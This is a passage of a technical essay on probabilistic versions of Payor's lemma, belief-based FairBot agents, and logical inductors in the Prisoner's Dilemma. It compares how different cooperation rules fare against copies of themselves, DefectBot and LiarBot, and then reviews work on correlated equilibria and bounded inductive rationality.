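- **Comparison.** If T proves a → b, then T proves P('a') ≤ P('b').
- **A fixed threshold.** p is strictly between 0 and 1.

The lemma is that if T proves Bel(Bel x → x) → x, then T proves x:

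1. x → (Bel x → x), a tautology.
2. Bel x → Bel(Bel x → x), because by comparison the sentence on the right of line 1 is at least as probable as x.
3. Bel(Bel x → x) → x, by the premise.
4. Bel x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. Bel(Bel x → x), because line 4 is a theorem and so has probability 1, which is above p.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Demski warned that the assumptions might not be reasonable. They are consistent, but only because one can give every sentence, including contradictions, probability 1. A useful theory also needs the ordinary rules of probability, and Demski didn't know whether the assumptions would be consistent with those rules.

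The probabilistic lemma is a theorem about at least one sensible theory of probability, Cieśliński and colleagues' consistent system RKf. RKf's form of necessitation is Demski's first assumption. If RKf proves a → b, it therefore proves that this implication has probability 1, and P('a') ≤ P('b') follows from the usual rules of probability.

### Reflection and the new rule

The reflective assignments of 2013 need a separate argument, because their theory T doesn't contain any axioms about P. We can apply the reflection principle directly to an agent that follows the group rule with belief in place of proof. Let N be "this agent and its copy both cooperate", and let H be "if P('N') > p, then N". The source code gives:

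> N ↔ P('H') > p

1. Suppose P(N) is below p. By reflection, P is certain that P('N') is below p, so it is certain of H, whose condition is then false. Reflection applied to H makes P certain that P('H') > p, which is equivalent to N. So P(N) = 1, which is not below p.
2. Suppose P(N) is above p. N implies H, so P(H) is above p too. Again P is certain that P('H') > p, and P(N) = 1.
3. Suppose P(N) is exactly p. Then P(H) is at least p, and if it were higher, P(N) would be 1. So P(H) is also exactly p.

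Under the new rule with p = 0.9, N must therefore have probability 1 or 0.9. The corresponding sentence for a belief-based FairBot can also have probability 0, which makes defection self-fulfilling. The copies cooperate if P(N) = 1 and defect if P(N) = p, because P(H) is then not above p.

P('H') can equal p only if P assigns probability less than 1 to an elementary rule about itself, that H is at least as probable as N because N implies H. If P('H') = p, then P assigns probability 1 − p to H being false, which means that P('N') > p and N is false. But if N is false, P('H') is at most p, so H is less probable than N.

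We can exclude this by requiring P to be certain of every comparison P('a') ≤ P('b') for which T proves a → b. The 2013 fixed-point proof still works with this requirement. It chooses rational numbers close to P's actual values, and since those values satisfy the comparisons, we can choose numbers that do too. Under any such assignment, N has probability 1 and the copies cooperate. Reflection alone therefore can't replace Demski's comparison assumption.

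### Kumar's groups with different thresholds

Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, extends the result to groups whose members require different degrees of confidence. Suppose three agents have thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. Let e be the highest, 0.9, and let E be "all three cooperate". Each agent cooperates if it gives the following sentence a probability above its own threshold:

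> If E has a probability above e, then E.

If the probability of this sentence is above 0.9, it exceeds all three thresholds, so everyone cooperates. This implication is the premise of the probabilistic lemma with threshold e, so E follows from the lemma.

The step from the highest threshold to the others assumes that the agents share one probability assignment. Kumar gives each agent its own, and A's being 95% confident of a statement doesn't imply anything about B's confidence in it. Critch's theorem suggests fixing this by replacing "E has a probability above e" with "every agent gives E a probability above e". If each agent's assignment satisfies Demski's assumptions, so does this shared belief, and the proof works.

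Kumar tries to show that the 2013 assignments provide the necessary rules. The argument relies on the claim that P(φ) = 1 exactly when T proves φ. Demski objects in a comment that this is false. The liar sentence "my probability is below 1" has probability 1 under these assignments, but it is neither provable nor true. T can't even prove that 0 = 0 has probability above p, because its axioms don't restrict P.

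We could instead replace "T proves" with "P is certain" throughout Kumar's argument. Necessitation then follows from reflection. So does the comparison rule, except when P(x) is exactly p, because reflection then doesn't make P certain whether x is above the threshold. Kumar treats this case as if P were certain that x is not above it. Without that assumption, the argument shows only that E has probability 1 or exactly e, as with two copies. Here too, certainty about the comparisons rules out e.

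In an October 2024 note, Kumar called the post's framing somewhat confused and asked readers not to take it literally, but stood by some of its core intuitions. The group theorem holds in a theory that satisfies Demski's assumptions, such as RKf, but Kumar's derivation of it from the 2013 paper is unsound.

Another comment considers unreliable agents, supposing that when an agent's condition is met, P only has to assign its cooperation a probability above 0.9. For three agents, the probability that all cooperate is then above 0.7, so the argument shows that E has at least that probability. With ten agents, the same calculation guarantees nothing, since each agent can add up to 0.1 to the chance that someone defects. Demski replies that the conclusion has also changed. The original lemma proves that the agents cooperate, whereas this version proves only that P assigns their cooperation some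 probability, which is informative only if P's estimates are good.

### Trust in one's own beliefs is too easy to obtain

With belief in place of proof, the group rule cooperates with DefectBot, although Kumar describes the strategy as cooperating only if there are no defectors. Suppose an agent with threshold p meets DefectBot, and let E be "both cooperate". T refutes E, so by reflection P assigns probability 1 to "E is not believed". As with 2+2=3, P therefore assigns probability 1 to "if E is believed, then E". The agent then cooperates and gets nothing, while DefectBot earns 3 points.

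Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the sentence the agent has to believe has probability 1. The problem also doesn't depend on reflection. In RKf a refuted sentence provably has probability 0, so the same argument works as a proof.

An agent with the group rule cooperates with every opponent, except possibly when P(E) is exactly p. If P(E) is below p, the agent cooperates by the argument just given. If P(E) is above p, it cooperates because E implies the sentence it has to believe. The agent does cooperate with its copy, but we can infer little about the copy from this.

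Gödel's second theorem prevented this in the proof-based version. Demski's 2025 post calls □x belief in x, □x → x the reliability of that belief, and □(□x → x) trust. In PA, Löb's theorem makes trust in x equivalent to belief in x. With probabilities, an agent can be almost certain that its opinion about x is accurate while thinking x very unlikely. An agent that cooperates when it has trust in this sense can therefore cooperate without believing that anyone else will.

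The pair rule does better against DefectBot. To cooperate, the agent must believe "if my cooperation is believed, my opponent cooperates". Since DefectBot never cooperates, this amounts to "my cooperation is not believed". The sentence "the agent cooperates" therefore behaves like a liar sentence, and the same three cases show that its probability is exactly p. The sentence the agent must believe also has probability p, which isn't above the threshold, so the agent defects.

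This argument applies to any opponent that halts, defects and doesn't consult P, because T refutes its cooperation too. But LiarBot still exploits the agent. With q = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the sentence the agent must believe is at least as probable as LiarBot's cooperation, which has probability 0.95. The agent therefore cooperates, and LiarBot defects.

The table compares the belief-based rules for p = 0.9, assuming that P satisfies reflection and is certain of the comparisons. The first letter in each outcome is the move of the agent using the rule.

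| Rule | Against its copy | Against DefectBot | Against LiarBot, q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot's rule | C, C or D, D, depending on P | D, D | C, D |
| Pair rule | C, C | D, D | C, D |
| Group rule | C, C | C, D | C, D |

In PA, by contrast, the three rules are equivalent and unexploitable. A comment on *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* notes that proofs that the rules are unexploitable rely on inner necessitation. Payor's lemma alone does not establish unexploitability.

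Demski hopes to turn the lemma into a general decision procedure that also works in games without a predefined "cooperate" move. The 2025 post proposes a procedure based on proofs, but doesn't derive one for probabilities. The pair rule is the most promising of the three for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but its result against DefectBot depends on an exact tie. If the rule accepted probabilities of at least p instead of above p, the agent would cooperate with DefectBot. An agent that could only approximate P couldn't reliably tell whether a probability was equal to p or above it.

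## FairBot built from a logical inductor

The belief-based agents described so far look up probabilities that no program can compute. A logical inductor is a program that computes estimates of such probabilities and revises them day by day, so an agent can consult it. Levine suggests using one to measure confidence that an opponent will cooperate, but doesn't state a cooperation theorem. An agent that cooperates whenever this confidence passes a threshold may cooperate with its copy forever or defect forever, depending on which inductor it uses. Two changes to the rule lead to cooperation, but both let DefectBot exploit the agent.

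### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes the inductor as a stock market. Each sentence φ has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n, written P_n(φ), is the inductor's probability for φ on that day.

A deductive process outputs a growing list of theorems. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. A trader is an algorithm that buys and sells shares by producing a trading strategy each day, in time polynomial in n. The strategy sets the number of shares to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day's, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

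We measure a trader's wealth by valuing its holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world assigns true or false to every sentence, respects "and", "or" and "not", and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these valuations, over all days and all plausible worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents. A trader who buys one share a day gains 50 cents on every share once the theorem appears, without ever risking more than a fixed amount, so this trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

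Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one from three parts:

1. A budgeter scales down each trader's orders so that its losses stay within a fixed budget.
2. A trading firm combines the budgeted traders into one large trader, with weights small enough that their total losses never exceed $2.
3. A market maker searches for prices at which the firm gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which requires the orders to be continuous.

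The firm therefore gains at most $1 over all days. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm would exploit it too, so no efficient trader can.

This algorithm is far too slow to use. As a next step, *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016) proposes a theory of good reasoning on fixed hardware, such as a 1 GHz processor with 1 GB of memory.

### What the prices guarantee

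Most of the guarantees concern a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can write out efficiently. The sentences' proofs can be any length.

- **Timely learning.** If PA proves every φ_n, then P_n(φ_n) tends to 1. If PA refutes every φ_n, it tends to 0.
- **Approximate comparison.** If PA proves φ_n → ψ_n for every n, then the lower limit of P_n(ψ_n) − P_n(φ_n) is at least 0. For any ε > 0, the price of ψ_n is therefore more than ε below that of φ_n on only finitely many days.
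- **Coherence in the limit.** The price of any fixed sentence converges, and the limits form a coherent probability assignment that gives every theorem probability 1.
- **Knowledge of current prices.** Take any a < b and any efficiently computable margins δ_n that shrink to 0. There are errors ε_n, also shrinking to 0, such that "a < P_n(φ_n) < b" has a price above 1 − ε_n if P_n(φ_n) is inside the interval by more than δ_n, and a price below ε_n if it is outside by more than δ_n.
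- **Calibration.** Suppose PA decides every φ_n, and consider the days when P_n(φ_n) is between a and b, with partial weight for days near the ends. If there are infinitely many such days and the share of true sentences among them settles down, it settles between a and b.
- **Trust in later prices.** Let f(n) be a later day, and let I_n be a quantity that rises continuously from 0 to 1 as P_f(n)(φ_n) rises from p to p + δ_n. Write E_n for an expected value calculated from day n's prices, and 1(φ_n) for the number that is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 otherwise. Then the lower limit of E_n(1(φ_n)·I_n) − p·E_n(I_n) is at least 0. Roughly, given that the later price will be above p, the inductor already gives φ_n a probability of at least p.

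Timely learning holds because a trader could profit from any repeated failure. It would buy a share whenever the price of φ_n was below 1 − ε, wait for the theorem to appear, and buy another. No trader can do this infinitely often against a logical inductor, so the price must approach 1, even if the deductive process takes a million times longer to reach each theorem.

None of these limits comes with a useful bound on how long convergence takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function of a sentence and an error ε gives, for every theorem, a day after which its price stays above 1 − ε. With such a function, we could decide which sentences are provable.

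The inductor also handles liar sentences. If φ_n is equivalent to "P_n(φ_n) < p", then P_n(φ_n) tends to p. This price gets so close to p that no efficient trader can profit from predicting which side of p it will fall on.

### Two copies with a belief threshold

A FairBot can run a fixed logical inductor up to day n and cooperate if the price of "my opponent cooperates with me on day n" is above p. Here n works like the proof budget k. The game can still be one-shot, with n fixed beforehand, since the earlier days are just part of the computation.

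Let C_n be "this agent cooperates with its copy on day n". The two copies look up the same price, so they always make the same move:

> C_n ↔ P_n(C_n) > p

If the price is near 1 every day, the copies cooperate, and if it is near 0 every day, they defect. The price is accurate in both cases, so a trader has no mispricing to exploit. Coherence in the limit doesn't determine which case occurs, because it concerns the price of C_n long after day n, when the deductive process has already settled what the copies did.

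We can show that both patterns occur by adding a rich trader to Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm. Let p = 0.9, and suppose that the deductive process publishes each day's moves before the next day's trading. The trader buys 40 shares of C_n if the price is at most 0.9, fewer at higher prices, and none at 0.95 or above.

1. Suppose the copies have cooperated on every day so far. The rich trader has then lost nothing. All traders together have gained at most $1, so the ordinary traders have gained at most $1.
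2. The ordinary traders must never fall more than $2 below where they started, so they can lose at most $3 on day n.
3. Suppose the price of C_n were 0.9 or less. In a world where C_n is true, the rich trader would gain at least $4 on its 40 shares. The market maker allows a combined gain of at most 50 cents, so the ordinary traders would have to lose at least $3.50, which their budgets don't permit.
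4. The price is therefore above 0.9, and the copies cooperate on day n too.

The rich trader cannot lose more than one day's stake, so including it doesn't let anyone else exploit the market, and the prices still form a logical inductor. Each C_n is true, and PA can verify it by running the computation, so the price tends to 1.

If we replace the buyer with a rich trader that sells five shares whenever the price is above 0.9, then by the same argument the price never exceeds 0.9, the copies defect every day, and the price tends to 0. Both inductors meet the criterion, so the criterion alone can't guarantee cooperation.

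The forum post *Logical inductors in multistable situations* discusses the more general case of a sentence whose value depends on its own price. One of its examples has possible solutions at 0, 1/2 and 1, the same as C_n when p = 1/2. A reply explains that the logical induction criterion doesn't require any particular answer. The answer the published algorithm produces depends on how it weights the traders.

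### What happens at the threshold

The remaining solution is a price very close to p. Under exact reflection, a cooperation sentence with probability p is false, so the copies defect. An inductor's price can fall slightly above p on some days and slightly below it on others. If p = 0.9 and the price stays near p, calibration requires the copies to cooperate on about 90% of days, assuming that this share converges.

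Against other opponents, calibration gives the threshold agent some protection. The claim that DefectBot cooperates is refutable every day, so its price tends to 0 and the agent cooperates with DefectBot on only finitely many days. LiarBot also does less damage than under exact reflection. Suppose LiarBot cooperates on day n if and only if the price of its cooperation is below 0.95. That price tends to 0.95, so an agent with p = 0.9 eventually cooperates every day. LiarBot cooperates on about 95% of days, if that frequency converges. The agent then averages 1.90 points and LiarBot 2.05, instead of 0 and 3.

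This protection fails if LiarBot's cutoff is exactly p. The price then hovers around 0.9. When it is slightly above 0.9, the agent cooperates and LiarBot defects, and when it is slightly below, they do the reverse. The agent does well on average, at about 2.7 points a day, but LiarBot defects every time the agent cooperates. Calibration can't prevent this because it only applies to sets of days that a continuous function of the price can pick out, and the days when the price is slightly above 0.9 aren't such a set.

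### Replacing the threshold with a probability

We can remove the jump at p by making the agent's probability of cooperating rise continuously with the price. For example, it could rise in a straight line from 0 at a price of 0.85 to 1 at a price of 0.95. Small changes in the price then have only small effects. But self-play still has three solutions, because the probability of cooperating equals the price at 0, about 0.944 and 1. The solution at 0 is steady defection, so smoothing alone doesn't rule it out.

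A different rule does. Let the agent cooperate with probability

> ε + (1 − ε) × (price of "my opponent cooperates")

This is ε-grounded FairBot with the price in place of the simulation.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the price of the copy's cooperation is 0.5. The agent's cooperation has the same price, so the copy cooperates with probability 0.55. A share in the copy's cooperation then costs 50 cents but is worth 55 cents on average, so traders gain by buying until the price reaches 1.

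Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem on pseudorandom sequences makes this precise. Suppose that φ_n comes true with a frequency that may vary from day to day and with the prices, and that no efficient trader can find a pattern beyond this frequency. Then P_n(φ_n) approaches the frequency. Let a_n and b_n be the prices of the two copies' cooperation. If the copies' random numbers are unpredictable in this sense, then in the limit:

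1. a_n is close to ε + (1 − ε)b_n, so 1 − a_n is close to (1 − ε)(1 − b_n).
2. By symmetry, 1 − b_n is close to (1 − ε)(1 − a_n).
3. So 1 − a_n is close to (1 − ε)²(1 − a_n), which is possible only if a_n tends to 1.

The same holds for b_n, so for every logical inductor the two copies might share, both cooperate with a probability that tends to 1. The random numbers could come from digits of π too far out for traders to compute in time, but the agent itself would then have to compute them.

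This agent has the same drawback as grounded FairBot. The price of DefectBot's cooperation tends to 0, so the agent's probability of cooperating with DefectBot tends to ε. If an opponent cooperates with a steady, unpredictable probability q, the payoffs approach those of a match between grounded FairBot and that opponent.

### Payor's argument, day by day

The probabilistic version of Payor's lemma requires every theorem to have probability 1, and a weaker sentence to be at least as probable as a stronger one. But on a given day, a logical inductor may still assign a theorem a low probability, or assign a stronger sentence a slightly higher probability than a weaker one.

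*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* doesn't discuss inductors. Kumar's 2023 post uses the reflective assignments of 2013, and Demski's 2025 procedure uses proofs. LessWrong's overview page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still says the lemma would provide cooperation under uncertainty if the probabilistic version works out. However, a short argument is enough to show that two copies sharing an inductor cooperate.

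Let E_n be "both copies cooperate on day n", and let H_n be "if P_n(E_n) > p, then E_n". The copies follow the group rule with prices, so they cooperate if and only if P_n(H_n) > p. Assume for now that P_n(H_n) ≥ P_n(E_n) for every n.

1. If P_n(E_n) is at most p, the condition in H_n is false, so H_n is true.
2. If P_n(E_n) is above p, then so is P_n(H_n). The copies therefore cooperate, which makes E_n true, and H_n is true again.
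3. So H_n is true every day. PA can prove each H_n by running the inductor up to day n.
4. By timely learning, P_n(H_n) tends to 1.
5. From some day on, P_n(H_n) is above p, and the copies always cooperate.

The delay in necessitation matters only at step 4, where it may cause defection on finitely many days, and no general formula gives the number of days.

The assumption about prices matters at step 2. E_n → H_n is a tautology, so a trader can buy H_n and sell E_n without risk whenever H_n is cheaper. The trader can do this on a scale that grows like 4^n, so in any logical inductor the price of H_n can fall below that of E_n by at most a constant times 2^−n. This bound is enough for step 2 unless both prices are extremely close to p. To exclude that case, we need an inductor whose prices are exactly consistent with tautologies. Sam Eisenstat mentions the possibility of making inductors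 propositionally consistent in a comment on Garrabrant (2017), *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*.

The group rule still fails against DefectBot for the same reason as before. The price of "both cooperate" tends to 0, so the price of H_n tends to 1, and the agent always cooperates from some day on.

The same argument applies to the pair rule in self-play, because two identical copies that share an inductor run the same computation. Under exact reflection, the pair rule also defects against DefectBot, but only because of an exact tie at p. With an inductor, the tie breaks differently. Let A_n be "the agent cooperates on day n". The agent cooperates if the price of "if P_n(A_n) > p, then DefectBot cooperates" is above p. Since DefectBot never cooperates, this sentence is equivalent to "P_n(A_n) is at most p".

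A price of A_n clearly below p would therefore make the agent cooperate, and a price clearly above p would make it defect. A_n again behaves like a liar sentence, and its price tends to p. If the share of days on which the agent cooperates converges, its limit is p. With p = 0.9, the agent cooperates with DefectBot on about nine days in ten and averages 0.1 points. With a higher threshold, it cooperates more often and scores less.

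The table compares the four rules. The entries for the group and pair rules assume prices that respect tautologies exactly.

| Rule | Against its copy | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold p | depends on the inductor | defects from some day on |
| Probability ε + (1 − ε) × price | cooperates with probability tending to 1 | cooperates with probability tending to ε |
| Group rule | cooperates from some day on | cooperates from some day on |
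| Pair rule | cooperates from some day on | cooperates on a share p of days, if the share settles |

### Players who maximise their payoff

The agents described so far follow fixed rules written for the Prisoner's Dilemma. A more general player would use the inductor to estimate the payoff of each action and choose the best one. The forum post *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* studies such players in a game repeated every day. Each player takes the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it, except on a share of days, shrinking to zero, when it tries other actions.

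A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint outcomes such that, if a mediator draws an outcome and tells each player only its own part, no player gains by doing something else. The post considers finitely many players with finitely many actions, and looks at how often each joint outcome has occurred up to a given day. Any limit of these frequencies, even along a subsequence of days, is a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game if the players have "no subjective dependencies". This means that, in the limit, a player's probabilities for the others' moves don't depend on its own move.

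The proof adapts a 1997 result about calibrated learning. It divides the possible prices for the joint outcomes into small regions. In each region, calibration makes the frequencies of the outcomes match the prices. A player almost never takes an action in a region where that action isn't a best response to the others' predicted moves. The predictions to which a given action is a best response form a convex set, so the action remains a best response when we average over all the regions where the player takes it.

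In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this theorem implies that if the condition holds, the share of days with any cooperation shrinks to zero. A player told to cooperate always gains a point by defecting, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both players to always defect.

The condition fails for identical copies that share an inductor and explore on the same days. Each copy's move then reveals the other's. Cooperation earns 2 points whenever they try it and defection earns 1, so they learn to cooperate. A commenter on the post asked whether the condition provably holds in any non-trivial case, such as perfectly symmetric players, and got no answer there.

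The condition can also fail if one player is much more powerful. The post's example is a version of matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one tries to match while the other tries not to. A strong inductor can predict a weaker one's choice except when the weaker one explores. The weaker player's move then carries information about its opponent's, and play can settle on an outcome that isn't a correlated equilibrium.

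Even when the theorem applies, traders with a lot of money can influence which equilibrium results. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each prefers that the other swerve. Suppose one player's inductor starts with a rich trader that makes swerving look bad on even days, and the other player's starts with one that does the same on odd days. The players may learn to take turns swerving, and keep doing so after those traders run out of money. The post gives this as a plausible example but does not prove it.

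### Garrabrant's two obstacles

Garrabrant's post identifies two problems for agents that choose by conditional expected payoff. One is that an agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take. Suppose it can take either $5 or $10. A rich trader could bet that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. As long as the agent takes the $5, the market cancels this bet and the trader loses nothing, so the agent can keep taking the $5 forever.

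Random exploration gives the agent evidence about both actions. If it takes each action at least a small fraction of the time, it learns to take the $10 on almost all other occasions. But the agent doesn't choose exploratory actions in its usual way, and others may be unable to predict them. Suppose the agent also receives $100 multiplied by the price of "the agent takes the $5". An agent that everyone expects to take the $5 would get about $105. But the price doesn't change when the agent explores, so within any one day taking the $10 always looks $5 better. The agent learns to take the $10 and ends up with little more than $10.

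The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. If the agent starts by cooperating, the opponent can't predict its occasional random defections, so it cooperates even then. Those defections earn the agent 3 points instead of 2, so it learns to defect. The opponent learns to predict this and defects too. The agents built on FairBot avoid this problem because they never estimate the payoff of defecting.

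The other obstacle is that an agent can have information it would do better to ignore. Suppose an agent chooses between $5 and $10 after seeing the result of a coin toss, which a powerful predictor doesn't know. If the coin lands heads, the agent also receives $100 multiplied by the predictor's probability that it would take the $5 after tails. The best policy is to take the $10 after heads and the $5 after tails, for an average of $57.50. But after tails the agent can't receive the extra reward, and after heads it can't change what it would have done after tails. It therefore learns to take the $10 every time, for an average of about $10.

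An agent with Bayesian beliefs could choose a policy using its beliefs from before the toss. Garrabrant knows of no way to do this with an inductor, because an inductor's beliefs don't come from updating a fixed earlier set of beliefs.

### Testing promises instead of pricing sentences

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a criterion that applies directly to decisions. An agent faces a sequence of decision problems, and on each one it makes a choice and estimates its reward. The agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. A hypothesis is an efficient algorithm that recommends a choice and promises a certain reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations, and may dismiss it only if the rewards fall short of what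 it promised.

This avoids the rich trader in the $5 and $10 problem. The hypothesis "take the $10 and receive $10" predicts a higher reward than the agent can expect from taking the $5, so the agent has to test the hypothesis, and it passes every time.

Two identical deterministic copies of such an agent also learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they face the same sequence of problems:

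1. The copies always make the same move, so each earns 2 points when they cooperate and 1 when they defect.
2. The hypothesis "cooperate and receive 2 points" keeps its promise in every test.
3. The agent can't dismiss this hypothesis, so its own estimate must be at least 2 on all but finitely many days.
4. Its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average in the long run, so its average reward must approach 2. The copies therefore cooperate on a share of days that tends to 1.

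The argument relies on the copies testing defection at the same time. For agents in general, Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, which shows that many outcomes are possible as long as each player gets at least what it could secure alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma a player can secure 1 point by defecting, so mutual cooperation is possible, but the criterion doesn't guarantee it when the agents differ.
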